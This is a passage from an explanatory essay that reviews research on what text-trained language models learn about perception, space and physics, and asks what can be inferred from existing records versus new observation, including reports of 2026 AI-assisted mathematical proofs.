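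Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker also needs the right intentions. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The name has the same history as before, but he is no longer using it for the emperor. They also argue that when someone says a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They think a language model has no such intentions, so the same sentence from a model means neither. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have a very simple intention to use words as others do, and warn against setting a higher standard for models than for small children.

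One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments is weak. They write that a model has only one vector for the name "Muhammad", so it might refer to a famous boxer when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. But modern language models start from one vector for a word and then adjust it repeatedly according to the surrounding words, so the name ends up with different representations in a boxing report and a letter from a bank. This doesn't prove that the model has intentions, but it does mean that the claim about what the vectors contain is partly factual, and researchers can investigate it by looking inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick the similar view that evidence about a model's internal representations should settle the matter, rather than thought experiments alone.

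The dispute over reference matters less for forecasting than either side's conclusion might suggest, because neither side claims that reference makes a system competent or that a lack of it makes a system's answers useless. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, reference requires so little that Luke achieves it with one false sentence, and they say that a model whose words refer might still be totally incompetent about the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's output is strictly meaningless, but they think people can still acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

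### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that thought doesn't require senses, so a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything is possible. Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case that makes this easier to imagine. A boy called Izzy lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages directly from his brainwaves. Over time he learns to use language competently and writes, among other things, "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably think he means it.

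Izzy is a good counterexample to the claim that reference requires ordinary experience of things, but his story is little evidence of what a machine can learn, because it stipulates that he learns to write. He also has a human brain, which may come with useful expectations about objects and people, and he can send messages and find out how others respond. A model learning to predict a fixed collection of text has no such exchange. The case shows at most that someone could think about the world without senses, and leaves open how much text, or how many conversations, it would take to do so accurately.

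### Which kind of grounding a forecast needs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking a woman how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She replies that you can take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue and get off at West 4th Street. They say that a person who gives this answer draws on beliefs about the places, while a model only calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. But a traveller who follows the directions arrives at the same station whether they came from a person or a model. The directions work if they match the subway, even if the model has never felt a train brake and its "West 4th Street" doesn't refer to anything.

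Planning is similar. A system can choose well between two routes if it correctly predicts where each one leads and how long it takes, and it would need to do this even for journeys that no guidebook describes. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, wants machines that replicate human language use instead of mimicking it. For forecasting, mimicry is good enough only if it still works when the training text doesn't supply the answer. Whether it does has to be measured, and can't be settled by a definition of meaning.

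Some failures of grounding do matter in practice. A text-only system can't pick out a coconut, or a contaminated dish of cells, by itself. A person can look on its behalf, but they need to know what to look for and describe it accurately, which is a lot to expect of novices like those in the laboratory trial. Giving the system a camera and training it on images would at least partly solve this problem without giving it a body.

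A missing fact can be harder to deal with. If a certain flask cracks when heated quickly, and nobody has written anything from which a reader could infer this, a text-only system may give an instruction that breaks the flask. It would make the same mistake even if philosophers agreed that its word "flask" referred to real flasks. Critics who expect such a system to fail at a particular task therefore need to identify something the task depends on that can't be inferred from its training text.

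## What text-trained models have learned about perception, space and physics

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person blind from birth could never understand colour from other people's words. He argued that such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant the flower's texture. Psychologists have since put questions of this kind to blind adults. Their answers help to separate two ways of learning from language: remembering what people have said about a thing's appearance, and working out its appearance from other facts.

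### What blind adults know about animals and colours

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 sighted adults and 20 adults blind from birth cards naming 30 animals in print or Braille. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then checked whether the two groups ranked the pairs similarly.

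They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which most of the studies below also use. If *d* is the difference between an item's positions in two rankings of *n* items, and no items tie, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give roughly 0. If two people rank five animals by size and disagree only about the order of the two smallest and the order of the two largest, the sum of *d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.8.

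The blind and sighted groups agreed closely about shape (0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less about colour (0.35). If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, one would expect the reverse, because colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words and shape was the hardest. Sighted people used few words for colour and tended to choose the same ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. The blind participants grouped bats with mammals by texture and with birds by shape. People cannot work out a flamingo's colour by similar reasoning.

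The same habit of inference also led to mistakes. When sorting by colour, blind participants grouped animals by evolutionary relatedness to some extent (0.21), whereas sighted participants didn't (0.03). The blind group seems to have relied on relatedness even though it doesn't predict colour. When sorting by texture, only sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together in a separate group. These animals have unusual skin for mammals, so a reader who knows only that they are mammals will misjudge their texture.

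Group averages also make individuals look better informed than they are. When blind and sighted participants ordered animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical. But individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group on only about 50 per cent of the ordering, compared with 81 per cent for individual sighted participants.

A later study of colour found a similar division. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) and the group's other work, only half the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. Yet both groups thought two stop signs more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour is part of how it works. Marina Bedny, who led the research, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See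 Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts."

The most direct comparison with a language model comes from the same laboratory. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Having many colours helped one object in each pair do its job, but was irrelevant or distracting for the other.

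Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups' estimates closely followed a third group's ratings of how useful colour would be to each object (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones). One blind participant, asked about the fairy-tale book, explained that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

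Answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correlated with those of both groups at about 0.5. It also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. But some of its answers differed oddly from people's, such as an enormous estimate for scrapbooking tape. It explained one answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", though it can't have reached that answer by seeing manuals.

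Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about an object's purpose or draws on a memory of descriptions. Language models are much better than people at remembering them. GPT-4 correctly identifies aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, which few people have had occasion to learn. Smaller models go wrong in the opposite direction from blind people, and may describe bananas as green, because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. In reply to the animal study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's language is little help with typical animal colours.

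So a person can learn a good deal about the visible world without seeing it, and can infer much of this rather than hear it from others. That is encouraging for the "figure out the rest" argument, but a text-only model lacks far more than sight, whereas blind people can still touch, hear, move about and ask questions.

### Rating words by the senses and the body

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense and through moving each part of the body. "Pasta", for instance, gets a high rating for taste. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with theirs.

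Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 words and four models, all now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Seven of the scales had no direct connection with the senses, such as how exciting a word is or how large a thing it refers to. Six covered the five usual senses and sensations from inside the body, and five covered movement of the feet, hands, mouth, head and torso.

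People disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people as much as they agreed with each other. The models did as well as a person in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

The models also differed from one another. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales. The two text-trained models had none, but neither did Gemini, which had trained on images as GPT-4 had, so these results are not good evidence that training on images helps.

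An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), compares the two OpenAI models in more detail. On the visual scale, the correlation with average human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For movements of the foot and leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Across all 18 scales, GPT-4 had improved more on scales more closely related to vision (a correlation of 0.77). One would expect this pattern if training on images had helped. But OpenAI had published little about how the two models differed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

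Hauptman and colleagues treat the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues use GPT-4 as an example of a model trained on images. If the version in the colour study was also trained on images, that study is weaker evidence than it appears of what a model can learn from text alone.

A bigger worry is that these questions may measure skill at giving ratings rather than knowledge. GPT-3.5's ratings of how easy words are to picture had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's ratings, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 probably had learned from its training text that an apple is easier to picture than justice, and probably had trouble turning that knowledge into a number on a scale.

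Newer work supports this suspicion. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model could label a photograph, but it was no better than chance at rating how visual a word is (its ratings correlated with people's at −0.08). The researchers then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate 1,572.

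They compared the model with people by treating each word's 11 ratings as a point in space. The distance between two words *a* and *b* is the square root of Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)². By this measure, "pasta" should be nearer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. The extra training raised the correlation between the model's distances and the human ones from 0.192 to 0.724. Afterwards, the model's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales. The lowest correlation was 0.56, for taste.

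The model can't have learned about words directly from training ratings that didn't include them. Wu and colleagues give "shouter" as one example. The original model gave it fairly flat ratings, while the retrained model rated it high for hearing and for the mouth. Presumably the model had already learned from text what shouting involves, and training on the ratings taught it how to apply that knowledge. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its English ones, as well as its ratings of movement, which the Dutch data didn't include.

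However, when the researchers trained the model on questions and answers about the same subject instead, its ratings improved only a little. A model can thus contain information and still fail to use it when a task comes in an unfamiliar form. If a model seems ignorant in a test, the tester may simply have asked the question badly. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on a model to fill its own gaps, because it may not be able to retrieve what it has learned when a task requires it.

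### Getting the senses out of word statistics

Large commercial models are difficult to use as evidence of what can be learned from text alone, because outsiders seldom know whether they were trained on pictures or on the published ratings themselves. Two studies from 2026 avoid most of this problem by using much simpler systems. They start from word vectors, which a program computes from which words appear near each other in a large body of text.

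Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings on the same 11 scales from 291 Mandarin speakers. They had vectors for 2,859 of the words and split these words into ten parts. They used nine parts to fit a simple formula that predicts a word's ratings from its vector, then applied it to the tenth. They repeated this for each part, so every word's ratings were predicted by a formula fitted without them.

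The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5 out of 5 on average and the formula predicted 3.0, which is in the right direction but too low.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did much the same for 34,110 English words and phrases with a small neural network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for a program that gave every word the average rating. Its errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for vision and hearing, which seems at first to contradict the Chinese result.

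The two measures can give different results because most words have almost nothing to do with taste. More than 80 per cent of the Chinese words had a taste rating below 1 out of 5, so a program can keep its average error small by guessing close to zero nearly every time, even if it can't predict whether people associate taste more with bricks or with windows. That failure lowers the rank correlation but barely affects the average error. The safest conclusion is that a program trained on text can separate food from furniture very well but makes finer distinctions of taste poorly.

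Gupta and colleagues also used their network to pick invented words, such as "crilollering", which it associated strongly with hearing. They then asked 281 students which invented words suggested each sense or movement. The students' choices correlated with the network's predictions on six of the 11 scales. This result is more about the spelling and sound of words than the things they describe, so it adds little here.

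That such crude methods can recover this much shows that text contains some information about the senses, but what they recover is rather limited. A rating of how strongly people experience coffee by smell doesn't tell anyone what coffee smells like, and a perfect score on all 11 scales wouldn't enable a system to detect by smell that a laboratory culture had gone bad. For many tasks, this wouldn't matter. A model that plans a chemical process needs boiling points, which scientists have written down, far more than it needs the experience of heat.

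### Looking for a board inside the network

The formula in the Chinese study is a simple *probe*. Researchers use probes to find out what information a neural network carries in the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. If *h* is one of these lists and *y* is a fact of interest, such as a city's latitude, then a linear probe predicts *y* as

*ŷ* = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* and *b* are numbers that the researchers fit to some examples before testing the probe on others. If the probe does well on the new examples, the list contains information about latitude in a form that is easy to extract.

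A probe can mislead in two ways. A complicated probe may compute the answer itself from partial information instead of finding it already represented in the network. The network may also contain the information without using it. Researchers can test whether the network uses it by changing the network's internal numbers and seeing whether its output changes to match.

The best-known experiment with this check uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games. The network received only the names of squares in the order of play, with no board, discs or rules.

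After training, the network's top choice of next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. An untrained copy chose illegal moves more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still did nearly as well, so memory can't account for its accuracy.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to detect whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, while probes of an untrained network were wrong roughly a quarter of the time. They then altered the network's internal numbers until a probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using something like a picture of the board to choose its moves.

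Those successful probes were small neural networks themselves, so they may have worked out some of the board position rather than reading it from the network. Linear probes had done badly. In 2023, the researcher Neel Nanda found that linear probes work well if they look for "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. The network represents pieces by whether they belong to the player about to move, while the first researchers had been looking for their colour.

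Othello-GPT is good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to represent whatever produced it. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, because Othello is wholly symbolic and the list of moves determines the position of every disc exactly. A written account of a chemistry experiment, by contrast, omits nearly everything about the room and sometimes contains errors. The network also had 20 million games from which to learn rules that fit on a page, and few physical processes have so many complete written records.

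### Maps made from sentences

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of tens of thousands of real places to Llama 2, a family of text-trained models from Meta, and fitted linear probes that predicted the places' latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when historical figures died and when books, songs and films came out.

They scored the probes by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

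*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *ȳ* is the average of the true values, so a probe that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. For places around the world, the largest model scored about 0.91. When plotted, its predictions form a recognisable map, with the continents in the right positions. The probes did much worse at the smaller scale of places within New York City.

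This answers part of the objection to Othello-GPT, because cities are physical things and people write about them loosely and incompletely. But it is less clear that the model inferred the map, since encyclopedias print the coordinates of towns and many writers mention that one place is north of another or an hour's drive away. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on whole countries left out of the fitting, accuracy fell. Part of a high score may therefore come from information about which country a town is in, which is enough to place it within a few hundred kilometres in much of the world.

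The study also did not test the map as a whole with the kind of intervention that made the Othello result so persuasive, so the model may carry accurate coordinates but plan journeys by some other means. The results suggest that a few trillion words of text contain enough geography for a rough map, and that a text-trained model from 2023 had organised this information so that it could be extracted with a very simple formula.

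### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can predict well with a wrong model of what it is predicting. For example, a planet might move in a perfect circle at a distance of 1 unit from its star. Newton's law makes the star's pull proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance. A mistaken law that used 1/*r*³ would give the same pull at a distance of 1, so both laws would predict this planet's path perfectly. The error would show only if the planet's distance changed. At a distance of 2, Newton's law would give a quarter of the original pull and the mistaken law an eighth.

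More varied data would rule out this mistake, but a large network could still fit the data without finding Newton's law, because it has room for many separate rules that each work for one type of orbit. Astronomers before Kepler similarly predicted the planets' positions fairly well with circles moving on circles, and they could always add another circle to improve the fit.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the paths of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. It learned to predict the planets' next positions extremely well. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. A network that had based its predictions on gravitation should learn this easily, because that force bends the planet's path.

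The network did badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and all of them were complicated and looked nothing like *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The network had apparently learned many local tricks for continuing a curve instead of a single law.

The same method casts some doubt on Othello-GPT. Networks trained on Othello and then given new tasks about the board tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even when the discs were different. That is enough for a network that only has to choose legal moves, but it means the board representation that Li and colleagues found may be less useful for other purposes than their probes suggest.

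An earlier experiment shows how such shortcuts can fail. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. One gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that don't exist and would have had to pass over other streets. Closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut its accuracy to about two thirds. Networks trained on random wandering through the city, instead of efficient journeys, learned a better map and handled detours better.

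Neither the orbit network nor the taxi network was a language model, and both were small by commercial standards. A large language model can also state Newton's law of gravitation because its training text includes it, whether or not it could have discovered the law from orbits. But when Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a similar force-prediction task to some leading language models of 2025, the models' answers didn't follow the law either. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a model may have information but not apply it when a task takes an unfamiliar form.

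Excellent prediction within familiar conditions is therefore weaker support for the "figure out the rest" argument than it seems. The argument holds only if a system can be right about conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a new material or an untried drug, and a patchwork of local rules would fail there. The taxi result also suggests that more varied training data would help. Networks trained on varied and even aimless routes learned more about the city than networks trained on good routes, but most of what people write down is closer to the good routes.

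### Physics on paper and physics in pictures

Some tests of physical reasoning use written problems, and others use observed scenes. Qiu and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 original problems, ranging from school mechanics to university-level physics, for a written test called *PHYBench*. The solver has to derive a formula from a description. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, got 36.9 per cent right, and the human experts got 61.9 per cent.

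Chow and colleagues (2025) tested the second kind in *PhysBench*, which has about 10,000 questions on images and videos. Some are about the properties of objects, and others are about what will happen next. People answered about 95 per cent correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that had trained on images, answered about half correctly.

Both sets of scores come from models that are several generations old, so they shouldn't be used as a ceiling for current systems. The contrast between them is more durable. A model could solve problems that are hard for most people, such as deriving an equation of motion, more than a third of the time. Yet a model failed half the time on questions that nearly everyone finds easy, such as whether a stack will topple or which liquid is thicker, even though it could see the pictures. Textbooks explain the first kind of problem at length, but hardly anyone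 writes down the second kind because readers already know the answers.

Like the orbit network's predictions, a benchmark score also can't show whether a model has learned the right idea or a set of separate rules that work well together. Changing the conditions, by asking about weaker gravity or an object of an unfamiliar shape, would be a more informative test than making the algebra harder.

### Four years of seeing

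Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He thinks there is too little text in total. In a widely shared 2024 post, he wrote that a large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each, and that a person would need more than 100,000 years to read that much.

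A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the two optic nerves have about a million fibres each and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes a second in total. So the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much as the model received, and it comes from sight alone. LeCun concludes that a system can't learn how the world works from text and needs something like video.

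The usual reply is that the number of bytes doesn't measure the amount of information. One moment of a child's view of the kitchen is almost the same as the next, and predictable observations add very little information. By LeCun's figures, the child's advantage disappears if less than about 2 per cent of the visual data is new. Text carries far more information per byte, because writers leave out what readers can guess.

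LeCun anticipated this reply. He argued that a learner needs redundancy to discover structure, since a network that learns by predicting missing parts can learn nothing from data in which no part predicts another. The retina also discards a lot of information before anything reaches the optic nerve. Both points are reasonable, and they leave the number 50 with little meaning, because it compares two quantities of data and doesn't measure how much can be learned from either.

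The development of blind children is a better reply to LeCun's argument. A child blind from birth receives none of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data but still learns to reason, speak and find a way around a city. If sight supplied most of what people know about the world, blind adults would have far more difficulty than they do in the studies by Bedny's group. LeCun's defenders can answer that touch and hearing also carry a lot of data, and that a blind child can push a cup and find out that it falls. That answer is probably right, but it shifts the argument from the volume of data to the chance to act, which no amount of video provides.

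Even if LeCun is right about text, his conclusion applies only to models trained on text alone. Developers can train a model on more video than any child will ever see without giving it a body. Video might show the model how a glass falls but not how tightly to hold it. Xu and colleagues' comparison of four models suggests that training on images may help more with the visual aspects of words than with those related to movement, but the results for GPT-4 and Gemini conflict, so this evidence should not be given much weight.

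## What can be inferred from existing records and what needs new observation

A model that has learned a great deal from text still has gaps in its knowledge. In the strict sense, premise 3 claims that it can fill them by thinking over existing records. Whether it can do so depends on why a piece of knowledge is missing, and there are four common reasons:

- The knowledge follows from what people have already recorded, but nobody has drawn the conclusion.
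- The records fit two or more answers equally well.
- The answer follows from known laws, but working it out would take more computing than anyone has.
- The fact does not exist yet, because it depends on what people will do.

### Conclusions nobody has drawn

Mathematics is the best place to look for conclusions that nobody has drawn yet, because theorems follow from their axioms regardless of what the physical world is like. AI systems found many such conclusions in 2026.

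On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

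Mathematicians can therefore be nearly certain that the proof is correct, although nobody fully understands it yet. Alpöge chose the approach and says Claude then "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He warns that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove.

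The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are less certain. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

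Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about what it shows. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. A Cambridge team later found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code does contain a solution.

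OpenAI's model has also solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, according to five physicists whom the company asked to check the work. That half concerns whether the theory behind three of the four known forces is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the main techniques had been available for decades, but too few people were able to combine them. Supporters of the "figure out the rest" argument say the same about knowledge in general.

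Witten guesses that the other half of the problem is still far off, because it has no comparable earlier work to build on. But recent forecasts of this kind have been inaccurate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

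These results strongly support premise 3 for mathematics, but mathematics has two advantages that most subjects lack. Lean rejects a flawed proof with little computation, so a model can try thousands, whereas a flawed theory of ageing may survive until somebody runs an experiment. A proof also needs nothing from outside the axioms. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how water flows, but real water consists of molecules and can't reach an infinite speed. If the equations allow infinite speed, they must stop describing water before the flow reaches it. Finding out where they fail takes measurements, or a more detailed theory supported by earlier measurements.

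### Records that fit two answers equally well

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows when more thought can't help. For two hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂,

new odds = old odds × P(records | *H*₁) / P(records | *H*₂)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the records are equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

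Suppose a machine has two lamps, X and Y, and the records show both on half the time and both off the other half. X might cause Y to light, or Y might cause X to light. Under either hypothesis, each of the two outcomes has a probability of 1/2, so a series of *n* independent observations has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many observations there are.

Now someone forces X on. If X causes Y, Y always lights. If Y causes X, forcing X has no effect on Y, which still lights only half the time. Each trial in which Y lights doubles the odds that X is the cause, so ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. A single trial in which Y stays dark rules out X as the cause.

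Another possibility is that a hidden switch controls both lamps. Forcing X can't distinguish this from Y causing X, because Y lights half the time in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to force Y as well.

A reasoner might still find the answer elsewhere, perhaps in the manufacturer's wiring diagram, but then the records as a whole favor one answer over the other. Anyone who claims that a fact is beyond inference has to show that nothing else on record bears on it. That is easy to show when the example is an imaginary machine, but very hard when it is a question in biology.

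### Learning from other people's experiments

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a much more general version of the lamp example, called the causal hierarchy theorem. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is whether people who take a certain drug recover more often. A question about doing is whether more people would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone. A question about imagining is whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

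According to the theorem, for almost every possible system of causes, the answers about seeing leave some questions about doing unanswered, and the answers about doing leave some questions about imagining unanswered. "Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

Even a perfect randomised trial can leave a drug's effect on individual patients unknown. Suppose half the patients who take a drug survive, and half of those who don't take it also survive. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The trial would give the same result in both cases.

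The theorem applies to a learner that has data but no assumptions about what can cause what. Someone who has good assumptions can sometimes work out the effect of an action without performing it. Epidemiologists worked out the effects of smoking this way, since nobody could ethically force people to smoke.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a language model can answer questions about the effects of interventions even though it only reads, because much of what it reads describes interventions. Clinical trials report what happened when doctors gave people a drug, and programmers on forums often describe changing one line and seeing whether the program then worked.

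Lampinen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained an artificial agent to imitate an expert. The expert first intervened on a few linked variables to find out which affected which, then used what it had learned to maximize one variable. The agent only copied records during training. When the researchers later let it intervene for itself, it found and used causal links that had never appeared in those records.

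This is a good answer to the claim that passive training rules out causal knowledge. However, it supports the loose sense of "reasoning alone" better than the strict sense, because the agent learned from the records how to experiment but still had to experiment to find the new links. A reader can use published results of forcing lamp X on just as well as the person who did it, but if nobody has tried it and nothing else on record bears on the question, the reader has to ask someone to press the switch.

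### Answers that cost too much to work out

Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s. In principle, the behaviour of a new drug or battery follows from them, but the calculation can be too large to carry out. To simulate *n* quantum particles exactly, each with two possible states, a computer generally has to track 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

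A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 32,000 years to perform 10³⁰. If the amount of numbers needed to describe a system doubles with each added particle, 10³⁰ operations are enough to handle each number once for only about 100 particles. A thousand times as many operations would allow about ten more particles.

Chemists avoid most of this computation by approximating. In density functional theory, the most widely used method, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes the calculation take about eight times as long. But the common versions of this method handle van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, poorly unless chemists add corrections. Such methods are most reliable for materials similar to those they have already been tested on. A brilliant reasoner might invent much better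 approximations, and nobody knows how good the best ones could be.

Chaotic systems such as the weather are a different matter, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *e* reaches the largest tolerable error *E* after

*T* = *d* log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. Suppose *d* is two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. It then lasts 20 days. Making it last 40 would take starting measurements a thousand times more accurate, and making it last 60 would take measurements a million times more accurate. Faster computers can't supply the missing decimal places, so chaos is partly a shortage of observations. The practical solution is often to do without a long forecast and keep correcting course, as a pilot does, but this also relies on new observations.

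AlphaFold shows how existing observations can replace a slow calculation. Physics largely determines how a protein folds, but simulating the process atom by atom is extremely slow. AlphaFold instead relies on structures that laboratories have already measured and compares each protein with related proteins in other species. Positions along the chain that tend to change together across species are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

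The program can predict protein structures only because researchers had already measured many others. In 1960, scientists knew the relevant laws of physics but had the structures of only a couple of proteins, so the same program would have had almost no data to learn from. Some of its predictions are also badly wrong, and researchers still check the important ones in a laboratory.

### Facts that depend on what people do

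Existing records don't determine next year's price of copper, because it depends on strikes, elections and orders that haven't happened. A good reasoner can estimate the price, but publishing the estimate may change it. If a trusted forecaster announces that a share will be worth $120 tomorrow, traders will buy it today until the price is close to $120.

Preferences are also hard to infer from existing records, because people often don't know whether they will like a product until they have used it for a while. A company can learn only so much from past sales before it has to let customers try the product. Altman's plan to ask a machine how to make money faces this problem, since the machine would need to know what people will pay for something they have never seen.

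In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried to measure how quickly the future becomes hard to predict. They trained a language model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, then used it to calculate the probability of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The descriptions became less probable for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off. The measure is crude, since a description of the 1960s may be improbable only because it contains words that nobody used in 1930.

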